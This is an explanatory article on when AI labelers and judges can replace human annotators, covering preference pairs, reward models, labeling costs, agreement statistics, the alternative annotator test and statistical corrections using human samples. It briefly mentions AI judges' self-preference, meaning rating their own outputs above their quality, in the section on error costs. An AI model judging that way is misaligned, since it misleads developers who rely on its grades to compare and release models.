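# Which evaluative judgments should stay with humans when AI labelers are cheaper

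## What is handed over when an AI model labels in place of a person?

Data labeling means recording judgments about items, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether a summary is accurate, or which of two answers is better. AI developers need very large numbers of labels to train models and evaluate them. Until a few years ago, people gave nearly all of these labels. Most were crowd workers, whom developers recruit through online platforms for short paid tasks, but specialists such as doctors labeled items that required expertise. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work at a fraction of the cost. An AI labeler is a model that gives labels a person would otherwise have given, and an AI judge is an AI labeler that grades or compares the outputs of AI models.

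A judgment may be worth keeping with people when annotators disagree about the item, the answer depends on values, the item is unlike any seen before, or a mistake would do serious harm. How much each of these reasons matters depends partly on how the label is used afterwards.

### One item, from prompt to label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what they can do about a landlord who has kept their deposit. The developer has the model write two answers. Answer A explains how to ask for an itemized list of deductions and warns that deadlines differ from place to place. Answer B is longer and warmer, and gives a 30-day deadline as if it applied everywhere. A labeler reads both and records "A is better". That record is the label, and the two answers with the label attached are a preference pair.

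To choose, the labeler needs some idea of what "better" means. A rubric (social scientists call it a codebook) puts the criteria in writing. One for the deposit question might give three points for legal accuracy, two for a step the user can take today and one for tone. Answer A wins under those weights, but B would win if most of the points were for tone. A rubric can also be written for a single item. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had an AI model draft a separate guideline for judging each preference pair.

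The pair then usually helps train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, the model's predicted probability that A is better is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody looks at the deposit pair at this stage, but it has helped set the scores of many answers that no person compared.

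### Three uses, and what an error costs in each

A developer can use the judgment "A is better" to train a model, or to measure a finished one by counting how often its answers win. Somebody also had to decide that accuracy should outweigh tone, and that judgment sets the standard for both uses.

A stray error in training data does little harm because, among a million pairs, mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel, but consistent mistakes remain. If labelers lean towards the warmer answer, the reward model gives extra points for warmth, and reinforcement learning can push the chatbot well past the degree of warmth that any labeler saw and approved. Noise can also do damage when the labeler is an AI judge. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for reasoning, drafting and transactional work, describes using a training method that samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each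 according to its score relative to the rest. An AI judge may score the same answer differently from one run to the next, so some of the difference in scores within a group is random, but the training treats it as a difference in quality.

When labels are used for measurement, there are fewer of them and no later stage corrects their errors. Suppose model X answers 82% of test questions acceptably and model Y answers 80%. If an AI judge rejects one in ten good answers and accepts one in ten bad ones, the measured scores will be about 76% and 74%. Both are too low, but X still leads. If the judge instead makes no mistakes about X but accepts a fifth of Y's bad answers, the scores will be 82% and 84%, and the developer will release the worse model. People who build evaluations therefore worry about errors that favor one model, above all self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to rate its own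 outputs higher than their quality warrants.

Errors in the standard are the hardest to see, because they affect every label and the labels still agree with one another. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) provides a small example. At the University of Zurich, Hartmann asked 73 people and more than 40 configurations of AI models to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment was plural, generic ("any expert worth their salt") or about one specific person. The instructions listed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but also defined statements about all members of a group as generic. Many of the people followed that definition, or went by the singular verb, and answered "generic", which was scored as wrong. The models tended to apply the instructions as written. Hartmann later revised the rubric.

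The flaw affected only three items, and accepting "generic" on them raised the average of the better human annotators from 78.5% to just 79.7%. But the flaw was in the reference labels, which are treated as correct when other labels are scored, so measuring accuracy against them could not have exposed it and made the labelers who repeated it look best.

### From human feedback to AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between responses to shape a chatbot's behavior. Researchers developed it from 2017 onward, and it became a standard last phase of chatbot training. Its bottleneck is the number of comparisons people have to make. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model makes the comparisons instead, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

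One way to specify what an AI judge should prefer is to give it a written list of principles. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, calls such a text a constitution and has trained its models with "Constitutional AI" since 2023. In January 2026, it replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons behind each aim. Anthropic said when it published the document that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings are the same kind of label as in the deposit example, but Claude produces them instead of a person.

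Under this arrangement, people contribute mostly the text, and AI models contribute to that too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two people as lead authors and "several Claude models" among the contributors. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments.

### How laboratories divide the work now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, states that the company still engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behavior. Çıtak (2026), in *Anthropic overhauls Claude’s Constitution with new safety ethics principles*, therefore oversimplifies in describing Anthropic's method as training on principles rather than on human feedback. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus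 5 lists preference data, feedback that users give with the thumbs buttons, and synthetic data, some of it from unreleased Anthropic models. The summary does not separate people's choices from models' choices in the preference data, so the proportions are unknown.

Chinese laboratories have gone further, according to their own papers. No developer needs a judge where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. How to grade everything else is contested. For its model Kimi K2, the company Moonshot combined such automatic checks with a "self-critique rubric reward", described in *Kimi K2* (2025), in which the model evaluates its own outputs against written criteria. DeepSeek then dropped the conventional reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the same network writes the answers and judges them against rubrics, and the reinforcement learning that improves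 its answers also improves its judging. The company reports that this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

Other teams still take the standard from people. In *Thomson*, AI judges supply many of the rewards, but the developers design and calibrate those rewards against the preferences of subject-matter experts, and trust them because of that calibration. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has an AI model write the rubric. People pick the better of two research reports, and the model is rewarded when its rubric ranks the two reports the same way. An AI judge also grades the rubrics, but the comparison with people's choices is the only part of the reward based directly on human judgment of reports.

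Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, give the fullest account of how labeling was divided between people and AI models. They started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about one million pairs over eight rounds, people produced "gold" labels and AI models produced "silver" ones. The team trained the reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. Wherever the reward model disagreed with the people, the team found similar pairs and had the AI models label them, using human-labeled examples as a guide. In the second stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs, people did no labeling.

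The gold labels also involved AI. Annotators could consult search engines and AI assistants, and for code they had an AI model run the program. Under the protocol, they could not leave the choice entirely to a model, and the team counted the labels as human because a person made the final decision. That seems a fair use of the word, but it means a "human label" in a 2025 dataset may be quite different from an unaided opinion.

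### What a label costs

The cleanest price comparison comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), in which crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled the same German TikTok comments. Labeling cost 8.3 cents per comment with crowd workers and about a tenth of a cent with GPT-5.2, a ratio of roughly eighty to one. The price of a human label depends mostly on how long the item takes. Workers spent around ten seconds on each of these short comments. Hartmann's pronoun items took more than a minute and cost 41 cents each with crowd workers and 69 cents with linguistics students.

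Expert labels cost far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts an oncologist's pay at up to $500 an hour and assumes five minutes per label for medical text, or up to about $42 per label. Prices for AI labels vary widely. *Behold Mythos!* gives the June 2026 rates for Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model, as $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output. If a preference pair and its rubric fill 2,000 tokens and the AI judge writes 500, the label costs 4.5 cents. If the judge first reasons for 3,000 tokens, the label costs about 20 cents, more than a crowd worker's label for a TikTok comment.

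| Labeler | Item | Price per label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Hakimi and colleagues) | short comment, two yes/no questions | $0.001 |
| Crowd workers (Hakimi and colleagues) | the same | $0.083 |
| Claude Fable 5 (estimate from list prices) | preference pair with rubric | $0.045 to $0.20 |
| Crowd workers (Hartmann) | pronoun in a Reddit comment | $0.41 |
| Linguistics students (Hartmann) | the same | $0.69 |
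| Medical expert (Unell and colleagues) | medical text, five minutes | about $42 |

These figures leave out the cost of writing and testing the rubric, which an AI labeler does not reduce. Hakimi and colleagues gave the model the same guidelines they had developed for people, word for word, and excluded the cost of developing them from both the human and the AI costs. The figures also leave out unusable work. Hartmann had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers, which raised the price of a usable label from 41 to 93 cents. Hartmann declined to estimate the cost of the AI labels, arguing that AI companies sell their services at a loss, so the price of a label understates its cost.

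To find out whether an AI judge is good enough, people also have to label some of the same items. Fifty expert labels cost about $2,080, or roughly $42 each. The same money would buy about two million of the TikTok labels from GPT-5.2. Unell and colleagues found a way to choose items that halved the number of labels needed in one medical dataset, where 25 labels gave as good an estimate as 50 random ones.

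Finding and correcting errors costs money for as long as the labeling goes on. If a crowd worker rechecks one TikTok comment in twenty, the checking adds 0.4 cents per comment, four times the cost of the AI labels. The total is still only about a sixteenth of the cost of all-human labeling. For items that are cheap to label, AI labeling therefore still saves money with a fair amount of human checking, and most of the remaining cost is for that checking.

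### Agreement beyond chance

Validation compares the AI's labels with people's, and the obvious measure is the percentage of items on which they match. It can mislead badly. Two raters who both say "yes" to almost everything will match most of the time even if neither reads the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of labels that would match if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own proportion of "yes" and "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

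When two raters agree on 80 of 100 items, their kappa depends on how often each says "yes". If each says "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for "yes" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "no", or 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6. If each says "yes" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11.

| | Each says "yes" to 50 of 100 | Each says "yes" to 90 of 100 |
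|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 40 | 80 |
| Both say "no" | 40 | 0 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | −0.11 |

In the second case, each rater said "no" to ten items, but they never said "no" to the same one. If "no" means "this answer is dangerous", what matters is identifying the dangerous answers, and the raters did not agree on any of them, even though they agreed on 80% of all items.

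Kappa in this form needs two raters who have each labeled every item. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing labels, and to scales where 1 versus 5 should count as a bigger disagreement than 4 versus 5. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. When Hakimi and colleagues had six crowd workers label the same 200 comments, alpha was 0.49, so the workers disagreed about half as much as expected by chance. An expert who relabeled 120 comments agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them, for a kappa of 0.73.

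Both measures depend on how common each label is in the data, so it is risky to compare values across datasets. They also measure only agreement, so when two labelers make the same mistake on the same item, it counts as agreement, whether they are two people who learned from one flawed rubric or two AI models with similar training.

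## How can one show that an AI label may replace a human one?

Human labelers do not always agree with one another, so a developer cannot require an AI labeler to always agree with them. The evidence a developer needs depends on how the labels will be used. If they will train a model, the developer can train one version on human labels and another on AI labels and see which works better. If the labels measure something, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable, the developer has to keep some human labels in the calculation to correct the AI's errors.

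### Training on AI labels: the TikTok study

The strongest case for delegation is Hakimi and colleagues' study of TikTok comments under the videos of six German parties. They wanted small, cheap classifiers that detect hostility towards immigrants. The task seems a poor one to delegate because annotators have to separate contempt for a group from criticism of a policy, and they often disagree about which is which.

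An AI model picked out the 25,974 comments that touched on immigration, and crowd workers labeled 5,000 of them. Three or six workers labeled each of 1,200 comments, and the majority answer became the reference label for testing. The other 3,800 each got a label from one worker and served as training data. GPT-5.2 labeled all 25,974. The team then compared seven ways of supplying training labels. Four used only 530 comments, chosen either at random or by active learning, which repeatedly selects for labeling the comments that the classifier predicts with the least confidence.

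| Who labeled | Which comments | Labels | Cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | random | 530 | $44 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 530 | $0.57 | 0.70 |
| Crowd workers | active learning | 530 | $44 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | active learning | 530 | $0.57 | 0.71 |
| Crowd workers | full training set | 3,800 | $316 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | full training set | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | everything outside the test set | 24,774 | $28 | 0.75 |

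The scores are averages over four classifiers. For hostile comments, F1 combines the share of flagged comments that were hostile with the share of hostile comments that were flagged. Macro-F1 averages that F1 with the F1 for the other comments, so a classifier cannot do well by ignoring the rarer, hostile ones. A perfect score is 1.

With 3,800 labels from each source, the AI labels did about as well as the human ones. With 24,774 AI labels, they did better than the human labels on three of the four classifiers, by 0.024 to 0.045, at about a tenth of the cost. Human labels still did better on the fourth, 0.740 to 0.718. On two of the three classifiers where AI labels did better, the two sources had performed equally at 3,800 labels, so the whole gain on those two came from having more AI labels.

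The cost comparison slightly overstates the AI's advantage. Hakimi and colleagues calculated 8.3 cents per human label by dividing the entire human budget by 5,000 comments, but the workers gave about 8,150 judgments. Each judgment therefore cost about five cents, and 3,800 of them cost about $194. The AI is still nearly fifty times cheaper. Each human training label was also one person's judgment, while the test labels were majority votes. Using majority votes for training might have closed the performance gap, at a higher price. However, the same six people supplied both the training and the test labels, which should have helped the model trained on human labels.

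How the team asked the question mattered too. In a pilot, ten crowd workers judged simply whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.175. The team then split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes.

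Splitting the question in two also raised GPT-5.2's agreement with the reference labels, from 77.3% to 84.4%. With one question, it tended to flag any comment that combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone. Among comments about welfare and economic competition, it flagged 28.7 percentage points more than people did. Using two questions cut that excess to 0.7 points.

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that AI labels have an advantage only with the two-question version, but the results in their appendix are less clear. At 3,800 labels, the one-question AI labels did worse than the human ones on all four classifiers. At full volume, they did better on three and fell short by 0.001 on the fourth. The one-question prompt also used a broader definition, which counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, so splitting the question may not explain all of the improvement. The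 experiment shows that a better prompt makes each label more useful, and that enough worse labels can make up for much of the difference.

The average scores also don't show where the errors fall. Every AI version in the study flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points, though people often disagreed with each other on that topic. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 flagged too much in general. The expert who relabeled 120 comments disagreed with it on 29, and in 26 of those Qwen3.5 had labeled the comment hostile and the expert had not. Classifiers trained on AI labels also made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. With human labels, 2% to 14% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels. A system that sends people only the doubtful cases would not catch these confident errors.

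The team is enthusiastic about AI labels in training but concludes that people remain essential as evaluators. The study's design supports this conclusion, since every score in the table compares a classifier's output with human labels. Without those labels, the team would have had several classifiers that disagreed and no independent way to choose among them. Scoring them against GPT-5.2's labels would have favored the ones that had learned from GPT-5.2.

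### The alternative annotator test

Few developers will train rival classifiers every time they want to use an AI labeler. Most compare its labels with people's and report the agreement as a percentage or a kappa, as political scientists often do with AI coders, but don't settle whether that agreement is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the AI represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does.

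1. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the AI labels the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. On each item, the researcher counts how many of the remaining people gave the same label as the AI, and how many gave the same label as the person set aside. Whoever has more matches wins the item, and equal counts are a tie.
3. The researcher subtracts the AI's share of wins from the person's share. A paired t-test then checks whether this gap is reliably smaller than an allowance, ε, for the AI's lower cost.
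4. The researcher repeats this with each person in turn, using a stricter significance threshold because there are several tests.
5. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people. With three annotators, that means two.

For numerical ratings, closeness to the other people's scores takes the place of matching labels.

Suppose the held-out person wins 15 of 100 items, the AI wins 10, and 75 are ties. The gap is 5 percentage points in the person's favor, with a standard error of 5 points. If the allowance ε is 0.2, the gap is three standard errors below it, and the AI succeeds against this person. If ε is 0.1, the same labels put the gap only one standard error below it, and the AI fails.

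Whether an AI labeler passes depends partly on ε, which sets how much worse than a person it may be. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because an AI labeler saves more where people cost more. But this gives the AI the most leeway in fields such as medicine, where a wrong label may also do the most harm. Researchers may choose another value if they justify it, and Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes as one of the grounds. In their experiments, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3.

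They tried the test on ten datasets with six models of the GPT-4o generation. These models are now old, so the pass rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern of passes and failures is more useful. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. For images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on questions about color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Each aspect of a task therefore needs its own test, because a single result for "lesion labeling" would have hidden this difference.

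In the only dataset on which no model passed, experts compared two chatbot conversations, much like the preference pair in the deposit example. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time, and two experts matched each other 66% of the time, yet GPT-4o did not succeed against any of the experts. It may still have been no worse than a human expert, but one cannot tell from these data. Most items had labels from only two experts, and when the remaining annotators disagree, luck largely determines who comes closer to them.

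Labeling a sample of 100 items with three annotators takes 300 human labels, which would cost about $15 for TikTok comments and $12,500 for medical texts at the rate that Unell and colleagues assume. The number of items needed depends on the allowance, ε. With ε at 0.2, the best model in most datasets began to pass before 100 items, and in half of them before 50. With ε at 0.1, it usually took 100 to 150 items.

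### What passing does not show

The test measures how closely an AI labeler matches the annotators, so, as with kappa, a labeler that repeats their mistakes scores higher. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the labeler that scores best on their measure always gives the majority's answer. Such a labeler never records a minority view, yet when the task is labeling hate speech, the one annotator who notices the insult may be the only one from the group it targets. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to such annotators or labels, which requires someone to decide in advance whose dissent should count for more.

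Rare labels cause a different problem. In a dataset of summaries, people gave 89% of the items the top score of 5 for consistency with the source text. Mistral-7B, the weakest model on most of the other tasks, passed on this aspect because it also gave mostly 5s. A program that printed "5" every time would have passed too, because at least 89% of the items would be ties. The kappa example had the same problem. The test can correct for it by weighting each item according to how rare its label is, but if a sample of 100 contains only one dangerous answer, the result for dangerous answers still depends on that one item.

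The choice of annotators can also make the test too easy. An AI labeler may beat careless crowd workers without being any good, and a researcher who wants a pass could hire such workers deliberately. Calderon and colleagues admit that they cannot prevent this and ask researchers to publish how well the annotators agreed with each other. They also recommend testing each domain separately, because a pass applies only to the kind of data in the sample. The same caution should apply to a new model version or a reworded prompt.

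Even an AI labeler that passes fairly may be slightly biased in one direction. Of the 5,000 TikTok comments that people labeled, 22.8% were hostile according to the reference labels, while GPT-5.2 marked 28.1% as hostile, even with the better prompt. That difference may not matter for training a classifier, but it would put an estimate of how common hostility is off by about five percentage points, and labeling another million comments would not reduce the error.

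The lean can also distort comparisons. With the one-question prompt, GPT-5.2's labels showed hostility as six points more common under the videos of the Christian Democrats than under those of the far-right AfD. In people's labels for the same comments, the difference was one point.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

In the usual procedure, human labels serve to approve the AI labeler, and then nobody uses them again. They can do more if they stay in the analysis. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers is acceptable. An AI judge labels N answers. People label a further random sample of n answers, and the judge labels those too. With 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable, the corrected estimate is:

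estimate = mean AI label + mean of (human label − AI label) on the sample

Suppose the AI judge accepts 84% of the N answers, but on the sample that people also label, it accepts three percentage points more than they do. Subtracting that difference gives an estimate of 81%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. On average, it gives the figure that people would have reached by labeling everything, however biased the judge is. This holds only if the sample is random, which is also why random audits can help against feedback loops in retraining.

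The AI labels may remove the bias of a cheap estimate, but the developer also wants to know how much precision they add. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the variance of the estimate, which says how far it would scatter if one repeated the whole exercise:

variance = variance of AI labels / N + variance of (human label − AI label) / n

AI labels are cheap, so N can be large enough to bring the first term close to zero. That leaves the variance of the difference between human and AI labels, divided by the number of human labels. With human labels alone, the variance of the estimate would be the variance of those labels divided by the same number. The correction therefore reduces the variance only if the difference varies less than the human labels do.

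If an AI judge disagrees with people on one answer in ten, erring equally often in each direction, the variance of the difference between its labels and theirs is 0.10. With 200 human labels, the variance of the estimate is 0.10 / 200, or 0.0005.

If half of the chatbot's answers are acceptable, the human labels have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. To reduce the variance of the estimate to 0.0005 with human labels alone, the developer would need 0.25 / 0.0005, or 500 of them. With the AI judge, the developer needs only 200.

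If 90% of the answers are acceptable, the human labels have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so 0.09 / 0.0005 = 180 human labels are enough without the judge. The plain correction needs 20 more. The judge still agrees with people 90% of the time, but its mistakes matter more when bad answers are rare. Out of 100 answers, ten are bad. The judge catches five of them and also rejects five good answers, so half of its rejections are wrong. In the first case, it caught 45 of the 50 bad answers.

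To keep the AI labels from making the estimate worse, the developer can take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human mean. The weight on the corrected estimate depends on how closely the human and AI labels move together. If N is very large, the best weight is the covariance of the two kinds of label divided by the variance of the AI labels, which is 0.8 and about 0.44 in the two cases.

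| | Half of answers acceptable | 90% acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of human labels | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Variance of human − AI difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 200 human labels with plain correction are worth | 500 | 180 |
| 200 human labels with the best weight are worth | about 556 | about 249 |

### Why a judge no better than the model saves at most half

The second column describes the frontier of AI development, where a new model does most things well and the available judge is no stronger. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for this case. If the judge's labels match people's at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are acceptable, then the squared correlation between AI and human labels cannot exceed one half. AI labels can then at best halve the number of human labels needed. A developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500,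 even with unlimited AI labels.

In the example, the judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers and the model gets 90% right, so the condition just holds. In every hundred answers, the judge makes ten mistakes, as many as the model failures it is supposed to help count. In the best case, it catches all ten bad answers and makes all its mistakes by rejecting good ones. It then rejects 20 answers, half of them rightly, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's labels are as informative as 360 human labels alone. This factor of 1.8 would approach 2 only if both the model and the judge became nearly perfect.

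Dorner and colleagues also show that, for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method using only these labels is more precise than the correction with the best weight. Letting the judge give probabilities adds information, but the limit of two still applies to the weighted correction if the calibrated judge is no more accurate than the model.

They then measured the possible savings for models that were current in 2024. On a multiple-choice exam and on chatbot comparisons, the savings from yes-or-no AI labels stayed below a factor of two, and on the exam they were often far below it. The one exception was when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2. When a judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, the savings slightly exceeded a factor of two if the judge graded a model five percentage points less accurate than itself.

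The theorem does not cover tasks where judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four, and if it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises to twenty. The gains can also be larger when a developer uses a strong judge to evaluate a small, cheap model, as many companies do. The limit is therefore most restrictive for the newest and most capable models, whose evaluation matters most for safety.

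Skipping the correction and relying on a judge with high agreement is risky when the aim is to rank models. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still give a model a score that is off by ten percentage points in either direction, and the direction may differ from model to model. Without further assumptions, only models more than 20 points apart are certain to be ranked in the right order, and leading models often differ by one or two points.

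Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which the judge ranks models in the exact reverse of their true order. The models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right every question the judge gets right, but some get more right than others. The judge marks each additional correct answer as an error because it contradicts the judge's own wrong answer, so the best model comes last. In an experiment where GPT-4 judged artificially improved versions of Claude, the ranking was badly wrong, although GPT-4 had 84% accuracy on the exam.

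### How many human reviews suffice

Until recently a developer who accepted all this had little guidance on how many human labels to buy. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the question like the planning of a clinical trial. The researcher first works out how many human reviews the study would need without any AI, a number Kim calls n*. A pilot study then estimates R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings can predict. If the AI rates N items, including the ones people review, the required number of human reviews is:

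n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

Kim's main example has a target of 200 and an R² of 0.70. With 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human reviews are as good as 200 on their own. The formula gives these numbers for other values:

| R² | 400 AI ratings | 2,000 AI ratings | Unlimited AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The last column is a floor of n* × (1 − R²) reviews, which no number of AI labels can lower. At an R² of 0.5, the highest value the theorem's conditions allow, the floor is 100 of 200 reviews. The judge in the 90% example has an R² of about 0.2 and would save at most 40 reviews, but even a mediocre judge is of some use. In Kim's framework, the AI never has to pass a threshold, because the study still measures people's ratings and the AI only makes the estimate more precise.

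The pilot is the weak point because it may overestimate R². If it suggests 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 reviews are equivalent to about 126 instead of 200, and the shortfall would not be visible in the AI labels. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R².

The item-selection method of Unell and colleagues reduces the number of human labels needed to measure how closely a judge matches people. Several other AI models first label every item. A program then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge agrees with these models to the same degree as it does over the whole dataset. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels on average to reach a given accuracy. It works only to the extent that disagreement among AI models resembles disagreement between AI and people. Because the program picks the subset, the human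 labels are also not the simple random sample that the correction requires.

Concentrating human reviews where the AI is least reliable reduces the number needed, but only modestly. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 depending on the aspect. In an example with 1,000 items, half are in a group where R² is 0.8 and half in one where it is 0.3. To match 200 human reviews, the best plan takes 33 reviews from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Reviewing the same share of both groups takes about 101, while a split with most reviews in the first group needed 195. In the more extreme cases that Kim examined, the best plan saved up to 12.9% compared with reviewing equal shares.

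Keeping an AI labeler's probabilities can also slightly reduce the number of human labels needed, at no extra cost. Most AI labelers return only one label, which doesn't show how close the decision was. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, for a probability for each possible label, and compared using all the probabilities with using only the most likely label. They estimated differences between groups, such as whether partisan news outlets publish more opinion than centrist ones, and corrected those estimates with human samples. Keeping the probabilities cut the human labels needed by about 6% to 12% for news sentences and 7% to 11% for reports of protests. For hate speech, the saving ranged from nothing to about 6%, depending on the model. Without any human labels, the probabilities gave better estimates than the single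 labels in only five of nine comparisons, so they are better used to supplement human judgment than to replace it.

All of these calculations treat the human label as correct. Kim assumes a well-defined question on which raters differ only through noise, and considers one human rating per item. That fits the question of whether a medical summary leaves out a drug. It fits the TikTok comments less well, because one crowd worker called 37% of the comments hostile in the main round and another only 16%. If 200 reviews came from the first worker, the correction would move the estimate from a million AI labels towards that worker's idea of hostility, and the estimate would be just as precise as if the reviews had come from the second.

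## Does disagreement among people mean that people should decide?

People disagree for several reasons, and asking a person to decide helps with only some of them. This limits an otherwise attractive rule, which is to let AI models label the items people agree on and send people those with wide disagreement, like that between the two TikTok crowd workers. The rule is attractive because it is simple and disagreement is easy to measure.

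### Careless labels, unclear rubrics and real differences

Some disagreement is random. A tired or careless worker picks the wrong answer and might pick the right one an hour later. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) contrasts this with systematic disagreement, which persists because the codebook is ambiguous or because annotators have stable views.

Coders can disagree because some are careless or because the rubric is unclear. Two United Nations speeches that Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave to people and AI models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* illustrate these causes. The coder has to decide whether the speaker presents climate change as a security problem. One speaker calls it "a risk to development, security and peace", so a coder who answers "no" has probably not read the text. The other speaker, from the Maldives, warns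 that environmental degradation threatens "the very survival of our people and the existence of our tiny country". Attentive coders split on this speech because it is unclear whether a threat to a country's survival counts when the speaker never mentions security. Someone has to decide what the category covers, because more careful reading won't settle the question.

People with different values can react differently to the same comment. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a comment that praises "brave girls" for "defying modesty/rape culture" and choosing personal freedom. One reader may find this encouraging. Another, who regards modesty as a religious duty, may find it insulting to pair modesty with rape. Both may have read the comment carefully and understood the definition of toxicity.

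If people disagree because some of them labeled carelessly, the remedy is more careful workers, a majority vote or perhaps an AI labeler. Lack of training can have a similar effect to carelessness. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students mark how sentences in TED talks express feelings or evaluate people and things. AI models agreed with a senior researcher more than the students did, although that researcher's labels were the only standard. If the rubric is unclear, somebody should rewrite it, because sending the item to one person adopts that person's reading without recording it. If people differ in experience or values, a single person's label represents only one of their views.

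*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a way to tell disagreement caused by an unclear rubric from real disagreement. Annotators first label about 50 pilot items, and the researchers revise the guidelines wherever these reveal a gap. Five people then label each item independently, and the researchers treat the remaining disagreement as real. They note that all five people give different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because five people choosing at random from five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time, and an unclear rule is more likely to split people between two labels than to make all five differ.

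### Fourteen political science studies, labeled again

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether texts that are hard for people to label are also hard for AI models. They took 14 published studies, drew 100 texts from each and wrote a codebook for one yes-or-no question per study, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, labeled the 1,400 texts without discussing them. Thirteen AI models, from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labeled the same texts, and 165 crowd workers labeled 20 texts each.

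The three coders agreed closely on negative campaigning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87) but no more than chance would predict on emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches (−0.02). The AI models agreed more with the coders on tasks where the coders agreed more with one another.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
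| Alpha between AI models and coders, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Disagreement among models when coders were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

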